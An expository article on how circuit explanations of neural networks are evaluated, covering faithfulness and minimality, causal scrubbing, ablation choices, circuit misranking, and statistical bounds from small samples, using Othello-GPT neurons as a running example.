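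|m(C∖K) − m(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|

is large. In a circuit made of P and Q, ablating Q alone changes nothing, which makes Q look superfluous. If the researcher ablates P first, ablating Q takes the score from 4 to 0, so Q belongs in the circuit. GPT-2 small presented this problem for real, since Wang and colleagues found heads that take over when the main ones fail.

Of the standard tests, completeness comes closest to testing exclusive use, but nobody can run it in full on any but a small circuit. The circuit that Wang and colleagues studied has 26 attention heads, and therefore about 67 million possible sets K. They tried groups of heads with similar roles, random sets, and sets found by searching for large differences between the circuit and the full model. The criteria supported their account overall but also exposed gaps in it.

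Later statistical tests suggest that published circuits often contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that a circuit for completing Python documentation passes a test of minimality, but that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits barely changes how well they approximate the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues use "minimality" more loosely, to mean the share of the model's connections that a circuit keeps.

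Both criteria would be useful for L0N377. The 2024 researcher thinks heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 all pass it information about whether B4 is filled. If any two of them are enough, ablating one head at a time would make all three look irrelevant. A minimality test would ablate one head first, then measure the effect of also ablating a second.

### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests whether a set of components is enough, but not whether the researcher is right about what each one does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety organisation, describes a way to test both at once. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph whose nodes are simple computations, such as "is the first number greater than 3?", and matches each node to a part of the network. The hypothesis then implies that many activations are interchangeable, and the test swaps as many of them as it can:

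1. Pick an input x at random from the dataset.
2. Start at the network's output and take each component that feeds into it.
3. If the graph links that component to a property of the input, pick a random input that agrees with x on that property, and use it for that component's branch.
4. If the graph gives the component no role, use any random input.
5. Work backwards through each branch in the same way, with the branch's new input in place of x.
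6. Run the network on this patchwork and measure how well its output fits the correct answer for x. Repeat many times and take the average.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a small network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, B does the same for the second, D combines A and B with "or", and C is irrelevant. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the network should perform just as well on one input when A's activation is taken from the other. C's activation can come from any input. A supposedly doesn't depend on the second and third numbers, so the researcher can also randomise those numbers where they feed into A.

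The replacement activations come from other real inputs rather than being set to zero or an average. A researcher who says a component doesn't matter usually means that its output carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work without it. Later components may depend on that output staying in its usual range. A random real activation keeps the range but removes the link to the current input.

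If the A4 rule is right, L1N421's activation in game 0 should be interchangeable with its activation in any other game where the rule's conditions hold. Causal scrubbing would also replace the input from the layer-0 attention heads, which the 2024 researcher left uninterpreted, with its value from a random game. The score would then measure the effect of leaving those heads out of the explanation.

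### Two hand-made explanations under the test

The Redwood researchers tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. In earlier work they had traced its algorithm by hand. They thought that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and close brackets, and that head 2.1 checks whether the nesting depth ever goes negative. They scored the results so that 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels.

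| Hypothesis | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| The three heads' roles, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| The three heads' roles, plus how head 2.1 gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. The test of the most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run. So a score means little unless you know how much the hypothesis claims. A hypothesis that claimed only that "the whole network matters" would score 100%, because it would permit no swaps.

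Even a figure of 72% can mislead a reader who takes it to mean that the explanation is mostly right. The loss under the most detailed hypothesis was 1.22, where lower is better. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of only 0.57. This doesn't make the explanation worthless, because the network is very confident and a few confident errors raise the loss a lot.

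The other test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "A B … A", an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. In the simplest account, a head in the first layer marks each position with the preceding token. A head in the second layer then finds the position marked with the current token and copies the token at that position.

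On web text where this trick was likely to help, the simple account kept only 35% of the performance of a two-layer model. The researchers then revised the account to let the second-layer head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more information from the current position. They also gave a separate role to three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. These changes raised the share of performance kept to 86%.

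This is probably the best evidence here against relying on spot checks. The attention pattern of an induction head is easy to recognise by eye, and the simple account describes it correctly. But the score showed that most of the performance depended on details the account leaves out.

### What a swap can and can't catch

Redwood Research also describes ways a wrong hypothesis can pass. If two properties always go together in the dataset, swapping can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. In the focus games, "neither B4 nor C4 is blank" and "B4 and C4 are both theirs" agree in 43 of 50 games at the moment a player fills A4. Only the other seven could show which of the two L1N421 responds to.

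Causal scrubbing also needs suitable inputs to swap in. In natural text, only one document might have a certain name at a certain position. Similarly, game 36 is the only focus game in which C4 is blank and B4 is filled when a player takes A4. But suitable inputs are much easier to find in Othello than in language, because a short program can generate random legal games until it has hundreds with the required position and move.

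A more awkward failure involves components that suppress a rule. Suppose a network uses a rule of thumb that works on most inputs, plus a second circuit that suppresses it on the rest. On inputs where the rule works, the second circuit only does harm, so a hypothesis that ignores it can score higher than it should. L1N421 may be part of such an arrangement, since later layers correct it in the seven games where it marks B4 or C4 wrongly. A test set made only of games where the rule works would favor a hypothesis that leaves out the correction. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever it would change the score most, to expose important omissions.

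Some of the doubts came from the team itself. A few months after publication, one member admitted being confused about what the percentages meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the scores they got could mean anything from good enough to useless. In a later review, a team member wrote that the results had helped persuade them to abandon interpretability research, and recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Someone replied that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on very small models, and that published accounts of how networks do modular arithmetic had held up when tested with it. Othello-GPT is larger than those networks but has a narrow task and exact rules, so it seems a better candidate for causal scrubbing than a general language model.

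### The score depends on how researchers ablate

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that a circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on how it is measured. The paper recalculated the score of the indirect object circuit, published as 87%, using different methods on the same circuit. The score fell when activations were replaced with those from single random sentences instead of averages, and when ablation was applied at every position in the sentence instead of only where the circuit required it. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, and in the version that best matched the original hypothesis the median was well over 100%.

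The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("When John and Mary … John") than when it came second. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided, but dividing for each prompt first and then averaging gave much higher percentages.

For example, suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89%, while the average of the ratios is (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. A prompt on which the full model barely distinguishes the two names can produce an enormous ratio, and Miller and colleagues saw a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They also found a wide spread among more ordinary prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Other researchers have since looked for the inputs on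 which published circuits fail worst.

Defenders of intervention tests can reply that some of these methods answer different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose program they knew in advance. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes this information and breaks the program, but replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing. So the connection belongs to the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues also tested three automatic search methods, and all three perfectly recovered the version of the circuit that matched the type of ablation each method used.

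The same goes for the indirect object circuit. Researchers can ablate with zeros if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name. If they take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name, averages over similar sentences are a better fit. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their method precisely and test a circuit as they state it, using connections if it consists of connections and particular positions if it specifies them.

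This answer works well for a single circuit whose researcher has thought about the question, but it doesn't help readers compare scores across papers. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

The same choice arises for head 0.2 in Othello-GPT. The head adds its output to the residual stream at every move, and part of that output may be the same in every game. Zeroing the head would remove any constant part along with the information that a player has just filled B3, so if the network then made errors, the researcher wouldn't know which removal caused them. Replacing the head's output with its output at the same move index in another game would remove only what varies between games, which is closer to what the claim is about.

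### Keeping components or keeping connections

The 2024 account of the A4 rule includes a connection from L0N377 to L1N421. A researcher testing this connection has to decide how to treat the rest of L0N377's output. Edge-level evaluation keeps the normal signal only on the connection to L1N421, while source-level evaluation keeps L0N377's whole output intact, including its effect on every other component in later layers. Source-level evaluation is easier to pass because it lets information travel along routes that the claim doesn't include.

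Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, the input was five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers searched for circuits separately on words of different frequencies, then identified the core of connections that appeared in every condition.

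Source-level evaluation raised this core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. In the largest model, the core got about 12% of the answers right when the researchers kept only the chosen connections, and about 97% when they kept all the outgoing connections of the same components.

These figures apply to the shared core, which is incomplete by design. The full circuits in the largest model already got about 88% right at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points to them. The danger is greatest when a researcher has found the right components but only some of the important connections. This could easily happen with a hand-traced circuit, since the researcher stops tracing when the explanation seems to make sense.

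Extra connections don't always raise a score. Miller and colleagues got higher percentages for the indirect object circuit when they moved from components to connections, the reverse of the pattern in the Pythia models. The measures differ, though, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, while a logit difference can overshoot the full model's. Some of the extra connections may push against the right answer, and dropping those would make the circuit overshoot. Whether the extra connections raise or lower the score, the researcher who includes them is scoring a different circuit from the one they described.

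Bayat Makou and colleagues added two simple controls that would also suit Othello-GPT. They ablated each of their 75 circuits while leaving the rest of the model running, and accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them. They also compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and the circuit performed better than every random set.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

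Even if everyone agreed on one ablation method and tested connections, a worse explanation might still get a higher score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts they measured behaviour, which for most tasks meant how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They call it misranking when the circuit with worse behaviour gets the higher faithfulness score.

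The experiments applied four automatic search methods to each of four language-model tasks with published circuits. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Those circuits were worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts and three sets of replacements for each, one point is roughly three runs out of 300, so many of these pairs were close to a tie.

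Ablating with zeros made faithfulness much less reliable for ranking circuits. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues made the competing circuits by editing the published ones. On a task that involved completing a range of years with a later year, ranking by faithfulness put 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order with activations from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros, which is about as bad as choosing at random. The circuits wrongly favoured under zeros were worse by about 25 points on average.

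Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, and one circuit may perform better than another on these unusual inputs for reasons unrelated to normal operation. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the full model's signals while leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore the signals at about 5% of the places where they enter components.

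Geng and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so their experiment shows more clearly that the altered context can change a ranking than how often it is the main cause. Their standard for which circuit is better also depends on an intervention, because they measured behaviour with activations from other prompts. When the faithfulness score used that kind of replacement too, some of the disagreement must have come from comparing two different measures on two small sets of prompts. They acknowledge that ranking circuits by closeness of probabilities and by agreement on answers need not give the same order.

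Misranking matters less for someone testing a single hand-traced circuit than for an automatic search, which may choose among thousands of candidates by score. But it does matter when two explanations compete. One researcher might think that L0N377 alone suppresses L1N421 when B4 is blank, and another might think that the attention heads also suppress it directly. A difference of a point or two between the two circuits' scores is weak evidence for either side. It would be more useful to test a prediction on which the researchers disagree, such as whether L1N421 fires in game 11 once L0N377 is off.

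### Six checks instead of one score

One practical response is to run several checks instead of relying on a single number. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that finds circuits in language models and runs six checks on them. CircuitKIT doesn't include Othello tasks, but each check has a natural counterpart in Othello.

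| Check | What CircuitKIT measures | A counterpart for Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness when connections outside the circuit carry their values from a contrasting input | Use activations from a game that differs by one move |
| Ablation | Faithfulness when components outside the circuit give zeros or averages, with a separate result for each method | Use zeros, then averages over games at the same move index |
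| Stability | Overlap between circuits found on two random samples of the data | Repeat the search for move detectors on other games |
| Robustness | Whether the patching score survives rewording and other contrasting inputs | Reach the same position by a different order of moves |
| Baselines | The circuit's score against random circuits and circuits chosen by weight size, all equally large | Compare L1N421 with random neurons from layer 1 |
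| Generalization | The score on a related task divided by the score on the original one | Find a circuit on random games and test it on championship games |

The first two checks use the same formula as Rai and colleagues, with performance on the contrasting input as the baseline. CircuitKIT marks the result invalid when that baseline is almost equal to the full model's performance, because dividing by a number close to zero would make the score meaningless. It reports negative scores unchanged, since they mean the isolated circuit did worse than the baseline. An optional seventh check measures how consistently an intervention based on the circuit works when the researcher runs the search again.

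Running several checks makes it harder to get a good result by picking a convenient ablation. It doesn't remove context distortion, because the patching and ablation checks both replace the signals around the circuit. The formulas also don't include pass marks, and someone who sees all six results before deciding what counts as good has nearly as much freedom as someone looking through plots. The pass marks therefore need to be set beforehand, along with the inputs.

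The choice of inputs also limits what these scores can support. The A4 rule rarely comes into play, so an average over all moves could hide errors in the few positions where B4 is blank. In the 50 focus games, a player filled A4 before B4 on only five of nearly 3,000 moves. A circuit that got all five wrong could still score above 99% accuracy over all moves.

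## The case against expecting one mechanism per task

An average over many inputs is easiest to interpret if the network handles them all in much the same way. But some researchers think a model often uses different mechanisms for inputs that people would put under one heading, such as "addition" or "the colour of a cell". A general claim can then fail even if the researcher traced the circuit correctly, because the claim also covers inputs that the model handles differently. These researchers would rather make claims about a group of similar inputs, or even a single input.

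### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), the interim report that presented the two Othello notes, conjectures that the network works out each cell's colour by adding up many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. The A4 rule is one example. The probability that the network assigns to a cell's colour also rises and falls from layer to layer, as one would expect if it were adding up rules that are usually right but sometimes conflict. The team couldn't rule out that the network had learned a single compact algorithm as well.

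A commenter on the post gave a reason to expect something like this. The obvious way to work out the board is to replay the game, because which discs a move flips depends on the colours that earlier moves left behind. That can take up to 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only 8 layers. It also can't start from the previous move's finished board, because the board for move index 30 has to be finished by the same layer as the board for move index 29.

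This argument doesn't apply to blank cells, which don't depend on flips. Even so, the 2024 account of blank cells involves different components depending on how long ago a player filled the cell.

If the network does work this way, a claim about it could be general in several senses. A claim about the A4 rule could be general in that the rule operates every time a player fills A4. A claim about the whole collection of rules would be much stronger, since some combination of them would have to give the right colour for every cell at every move. A claim can also be about a template, such as the claim that each playable cell has its own move detector, which describes 60 neurons that do the same job for different cells.

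Another commenter on the post suggested a way to decide when a long list of rules amounts to one algorithm. A Boolean circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem for inputs of every size takes a family of circuits. Theorists treat the family as a single algorithm if one program can generate every circuit in it. By analogy, Othello-GPT's rules might form one algorithm if a short description generates them all.

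The symmetry of the board offers a simple way to test whether a short description generates the rules. The opening position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection across either long diagonal, so in random games, whatever happens at A4 should happen about equally often at H3, E0 and D7. If a short description does generate the rules, there should be a neuron that responds to a move at H3 by marking G3, F3 and E3, just as L1N421 responds to A4 by marking B4, C4 and D4. If the network has no such neuron, the A4 rule looks more like an isolated case.

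### One circuit from two tasks

The same problem arises in language models, where there is no rulebook for deciding which inputs belong together. Rai and colleagues showed that a standard search can easily miss it. They mixed addition with entity binding, two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, seems to handle differently. In entity binding, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains.

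They estimated how much each connection in the model matters on each example, averaged these estimates over the dataset, and kept the top 5% of connections. They did this for each task alone and for a half-and-half mixture.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

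The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both tasks. It is mostly the two circuits put together. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

When a circuit search averages importance over a mixture of tasks, it can combine two common mechanisms into a single circuit and leave out a rare one. Suppose a connection has an importance of 0.8 on addition and 0 on entity binding. If the two tasks are equally common, its average is 0.4, far above that of a connection that scores 0.01 on everything. The search keeps it, along with the connections that matter only for entity binding. But if only one example in a hundred is an addition, the average drops to 0.008 and the search may discard the connection.

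A high score over a stated set of inputs therefore doesn't show that the model processes them all the same way. Testing a claim on a broader dataset isn't enough to make it general, because the broader dataset may produce a broader circuit that scores just as well.

### When variants of a task need different circuits

Addition and entity binding are clearly different tasks, so Rai and colleagues also looked for differences within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. For instance, one variant of the indirect object task had three people instead of two. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

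| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The biggest drops in faithfulness came from changing which item in a list the model had to recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, a circuit found on questions about the first entity had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Checking the circuit on dozens of prompts about the first entity would not have revealed this drop.

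The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Repeated sequences transferred every time, so changing the surface of a prompt doesn't always make the model use a new mechanism. One-way transfer is also ambiguous. The model may have two partly different mechanisms, or one variant may need everything the other needs plus something extra. For example, adding three numbers could easily include all the steps for adding two. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence for separate mechanisms, and they make up only 5% of the total.

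### Grouping the inputs first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples into groups before looking for circuits. Their version works as follows:

1. For each example, estimate how much every connection contributes to the model's answer.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total, and record only whether each connection is in the set.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per example and use a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar records.
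4. Search for a circuit in each group separately.

The groups are hypotheses, and the researchers tested them by checking which examples each group's circuit could explain. When they mixed different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. For GPT-2 small, the examples fell into four groups of indirect object prompts and three of repeated sequences. Splitting the same examples at random gave circuits that worked about equally well on both tasks, so the separation didn't come just from using smaller groups.

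Within a single task, the method was less reliable. It mostly separated the two variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly divided the examples between them, while random splits showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants, which someone studying a new task wouldn't know.

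Othello would be a good place to try this, because a program can describe each group exactly. If a researcher clustered all the moves that fill A4, the moves made while B4 was blank should separate from the rest. If they didn't, either the clustering would be too coarse or the L0N377 account would be wrong.

### Down to a single prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) go further in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* and trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They start from the attention heads that directly affect the answer and ask why each one attends to a particular word. They split what the head reads into contributions from earlier components, then remove the most important contributions until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. They then repeat the process for the heads that made those contributions.

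On the indirect object task, the resulting circuits formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small the clusters depended on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. This fits the earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that the published GPT-2 circuit's score depends on which name comes first.

Franco and colleagues also found that the same head can receive different information in different clusters. When they translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. So two circuits can contain the same components and still work differently, and a researcher who only checks whether head 0.2 is active in another game could miss the difference.

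Some evidence does favor a shared mechanism. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that describe it in words. On average, 73% of the attention heads it identified for a task appeared under both styles, and these heads also produced the same outputs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes from earlier studies of this kind that researchers should presume neither that a mechanism will be reused in a new setting nor that it will fail there.

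Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, make the single input their unit of explanation. They looked for the connections that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct needs to answer one particular question, including questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The usual faithfulness score can be wildly high on single inputs, as Miller and colleagues had found, and on one question it came out at 2.15. Wu and Barez replaced it with

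score = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1),

with the same symbols as in the usual score. A circuit now loses points for doing better than the full model as well as for doing worse. The circuit that had scored 2.15 scores 0.

One way to find a circuit is to write nine paraphrases of a question, search for a circuit on each version, and keep the circuit that scores best on the original. Circuits found this way scored about 0.6 on average on MMLU questions with 1.3% of the model's connections. Circuits found by searching on the original question alone needed about half of the connections to reach the same score.

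Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question used to grade them is bound to raise the score, just as the revised A4 rule was bound to fit the games used to revise it. But Wu and Barez checked whether the choice picked out anything real. In 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they switched off gender-related features found in the best and worst circuits. Switching off features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 on the logit scale, compared with 0.23 for the worst.

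Their results also allow for a common mechanism. For one indirect object prompt, they compared the circuits from all the paraphrases with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. Each had 500 connections, and 66 of these appeared in every circuit. A circuit for a single prompt may therefore be a variation on a more general mechanism. On its own, it supports only a claim about that prompt, and the researcher still has to show how far the shared part extends.

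### How much of the variety comes from the search

Different inputs can yield different circuits even if the model does the same thing every time, because the search is noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this noise in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of ablating each connection on each input. The effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

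This much variation doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism changes from input to input. A connection may do the same job on every prompt and have a larger effect when the model is more confident. The variation also doesn't prevent a good estimate of the average effect. If a connection's mean effect is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error over 100 inputs is 0.5 / √100 = 0.05. Connections with effects far above the cutoff will appear in almost every circuit, while those close to it will appear in only some.

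To see what this does to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing repeated examples, and searched for a circuit on each. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. With paraphrased prompts, the overlap was higher, about 0.80, so rewording alone didn't cause most of the instability.

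Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. This would be a useful check on any automated search. But many of the circuits in their experiment weren't good explanations. On average, those from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. Instability among circuits like these is better evidence about the search than about the model, and Méloux and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove there are several valid explanations.

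The explanation a researcher reaches also depends on the settings they choose. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how many components it involves. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

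Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits that range from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs. This is a serious problem for a claim that rests on one automated search. The disagreement doesn't show that GPT-2 small performs the task in several ways, since the model and task stayed the same and mainly the analysis changed.

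### Circuits that look different and do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer the strongest reply to the case for many mechanisms. They found 75 circuits for copying a word that looked different but were largely interchangeable. In each of the five Pythia models, they ran three separate searches for each of four word-frequency bands and three more for a mix of the bands. The task was always the same, so any difference between a model's circuits had to come from the words or the search.

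Circuits from the same band had little overlap. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections turned up in all three searches, although the circuits performed equally well on one another's test data. The circuits had at first seemed to specialise, because those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and those for rarer words were larger in four of the five models.

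The researchers then isolated the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuits, added them to the core found in every condition, and measured how much accuracy improved. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with words from their own band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% as large as the gain on the connections' own band.

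A looser core, consisting of the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits in every model except the smallest. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from a source prompt with words from one band into a prompt with words from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and crossing between bands made almost no difference.

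A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when one exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two built-in rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer broke copying but not the table answers, while ablating the MLPs in the same layers broke the table answers but not copying. This showed, before any circuit search began, that the six models used separate routes for the two rules.

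The search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six models. The average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the tests can distinguish separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct. Two mechanisms that share most of their parts in a large model would be harder to tell apart.

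Mahale disputes that different circuits are interchangeable, because the circuits in that study made mistakes on different examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples, when chance alone would give about 59.7%. But a third of those circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest got barely half the examples right, so they would be expected to disagree. The larger circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, also made mistakes on different examples. Since they came from different settings, this could reflect how each analysis disturbed the model rather than two ways of doing the task.

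### Telling the two cases apart

The results of Rai and colleagues and of Bayat Makou and colleagues are compatible. Changing how common a word is doesn't change the steps of a copying task, but asking about the eighth entity instead of the first, or adding a third person, may change what the model has to do. The same circuit could easily work across words and fail across positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues found much the same result on a subject–verb agreement task as on copying, but there too they changed only how common the words were.

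The two teams also interpret one-way transfer differently. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words got 92.1% right on common words, while circuits found on common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues would probably count that as a failure in one direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the common-word circuits. Size can't explain the one-way failures in Rai and colleagues' results, because all their circuits for a given model had the same number of connections.

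Overlap is a poor way to settle such cases. Among the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, the median overlap was 0.54 when circuits transferred both ways and 0.55 when they transferred only one way. Transfer is more informative, but it can also mislead, because a circuit that combines two mechanisms will pass on both groups of inputs, as the mixture of addition and entity binding did.

A better test is to ablate, in the full model, the connections that appear in one group's circuit but not the other's, then measure performance on both groups. If performance drops only on the first group, and ablating the connections unique to the second group's circuit hurts only the second, the model uses at least partly separate mechanisms. If performance drops about equally on both, the connections serve both groups and the difference between the circuits came from the search. If it drops on neither,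 a backup mechanism may be compensating, and the researcher has to ablate more before concluding anything. Repeating the search on fresh samples shows which connections are stable enough to test.

The account of blank cells in Othello-GPT makes a prediction of this kind. Ablating head 0.2 should stop the network from representing the cell filled one move earlier as filled, without affecting the cell filled two moves earlier. Ablating head 0.3 should affect only the cell filled two moves earlier. If either ablation affected both cells equally, the heads would not divide the work as the researcher concluded from the plots.

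## What agreement on 20 or 50 games can show

Head 0.2 marked the cell filled one move earlier in game 0 and in the 20 other games that the researcher inspected by eye. Nobody disputes these results, but people disagree about what can be concluded from them about all the other games. Arithmetic can settle part of that disagreement.

### How often a pattern could fail unseen

Suppose a pattern fails in a fraction q of all games, and a researcher draws n games at random. Each game fits the pattern with probability 1 − q, so all n fit with probability (1 − q)^n. By the usual convention, a clean run rules out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still open:

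q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Games checked, all of which fit | Highest failure rate still open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The failure rate may well be zero. The bound only means that 20 games can't reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from one that fails in 10% of games, because the second would still pass all 20 games 12% of the time. The formula also assumes that the games are drawn at random from those the claim covers. The researcher calls the 50 focus games a test set but doesn't explain how they were chosen.

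It isn't always clear how many games were checked, and so which row of the table applies. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that the network uses the circuit for blank cells across the 50 games, but *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes a check of all 50 only for individual neurons. The claims about head 0.2 and the full set of move detectors rest on about 20 games, which leaves open a failure rate of up to 13.9%. For head 0.3, the figure is 45% if "several" games means five.

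### Five games with a blank B4

A game tests a claim only if the claim's conditions arise in it, so the same formula gives very different bounds for different parts of the A4 rule in *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. A player fills A4 in all 50 focus games, but B4 or C4 is still blank at that moment in only six of them.

| What happens when a player fills A4 | Games, all of which fit | Failure rate still open |
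|---|---|---|
| L0N377 stays silent if B4 is filled | 45 | 6.4% |
| L1N421 fires if B4 and C4 are filled | 44 | 6.6% |
| L1N421 fires even if B4 or C4 is "mine" | 7 | 35% |
| L0N377 fires if B4 is blank | 5 | 45% |
| L1N421 stays silent if C4 is blank and B4 is filled | 1 | 95% |

These figures concern how often exceptions could occur. Whether the neurons respond to B4 at all is a separate question. If L0N377 fired in five of the 50 games for reasons unrelated to B4, the chance that they would be exactly the five with a blank B4 is one in 2.1 million. Even across the 2,048 neurons in layer 0, such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so L0N377 must respond to B4 or to something closely tied to it. It could still fail in a third of games with a blank B4, because a neuron with that failure rate would get through five of them without a failure 13% of the time.

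The researcher would need 59 games with a blank B4 to get the bound for that case below 5%. These make up a tenth of the focus games, so finding 59 would take about 590 random games. For a blank C4 with B4 filled, it would take nearly 3,000, but this estimate is rough because it relies on a single example to judge how common the position is.

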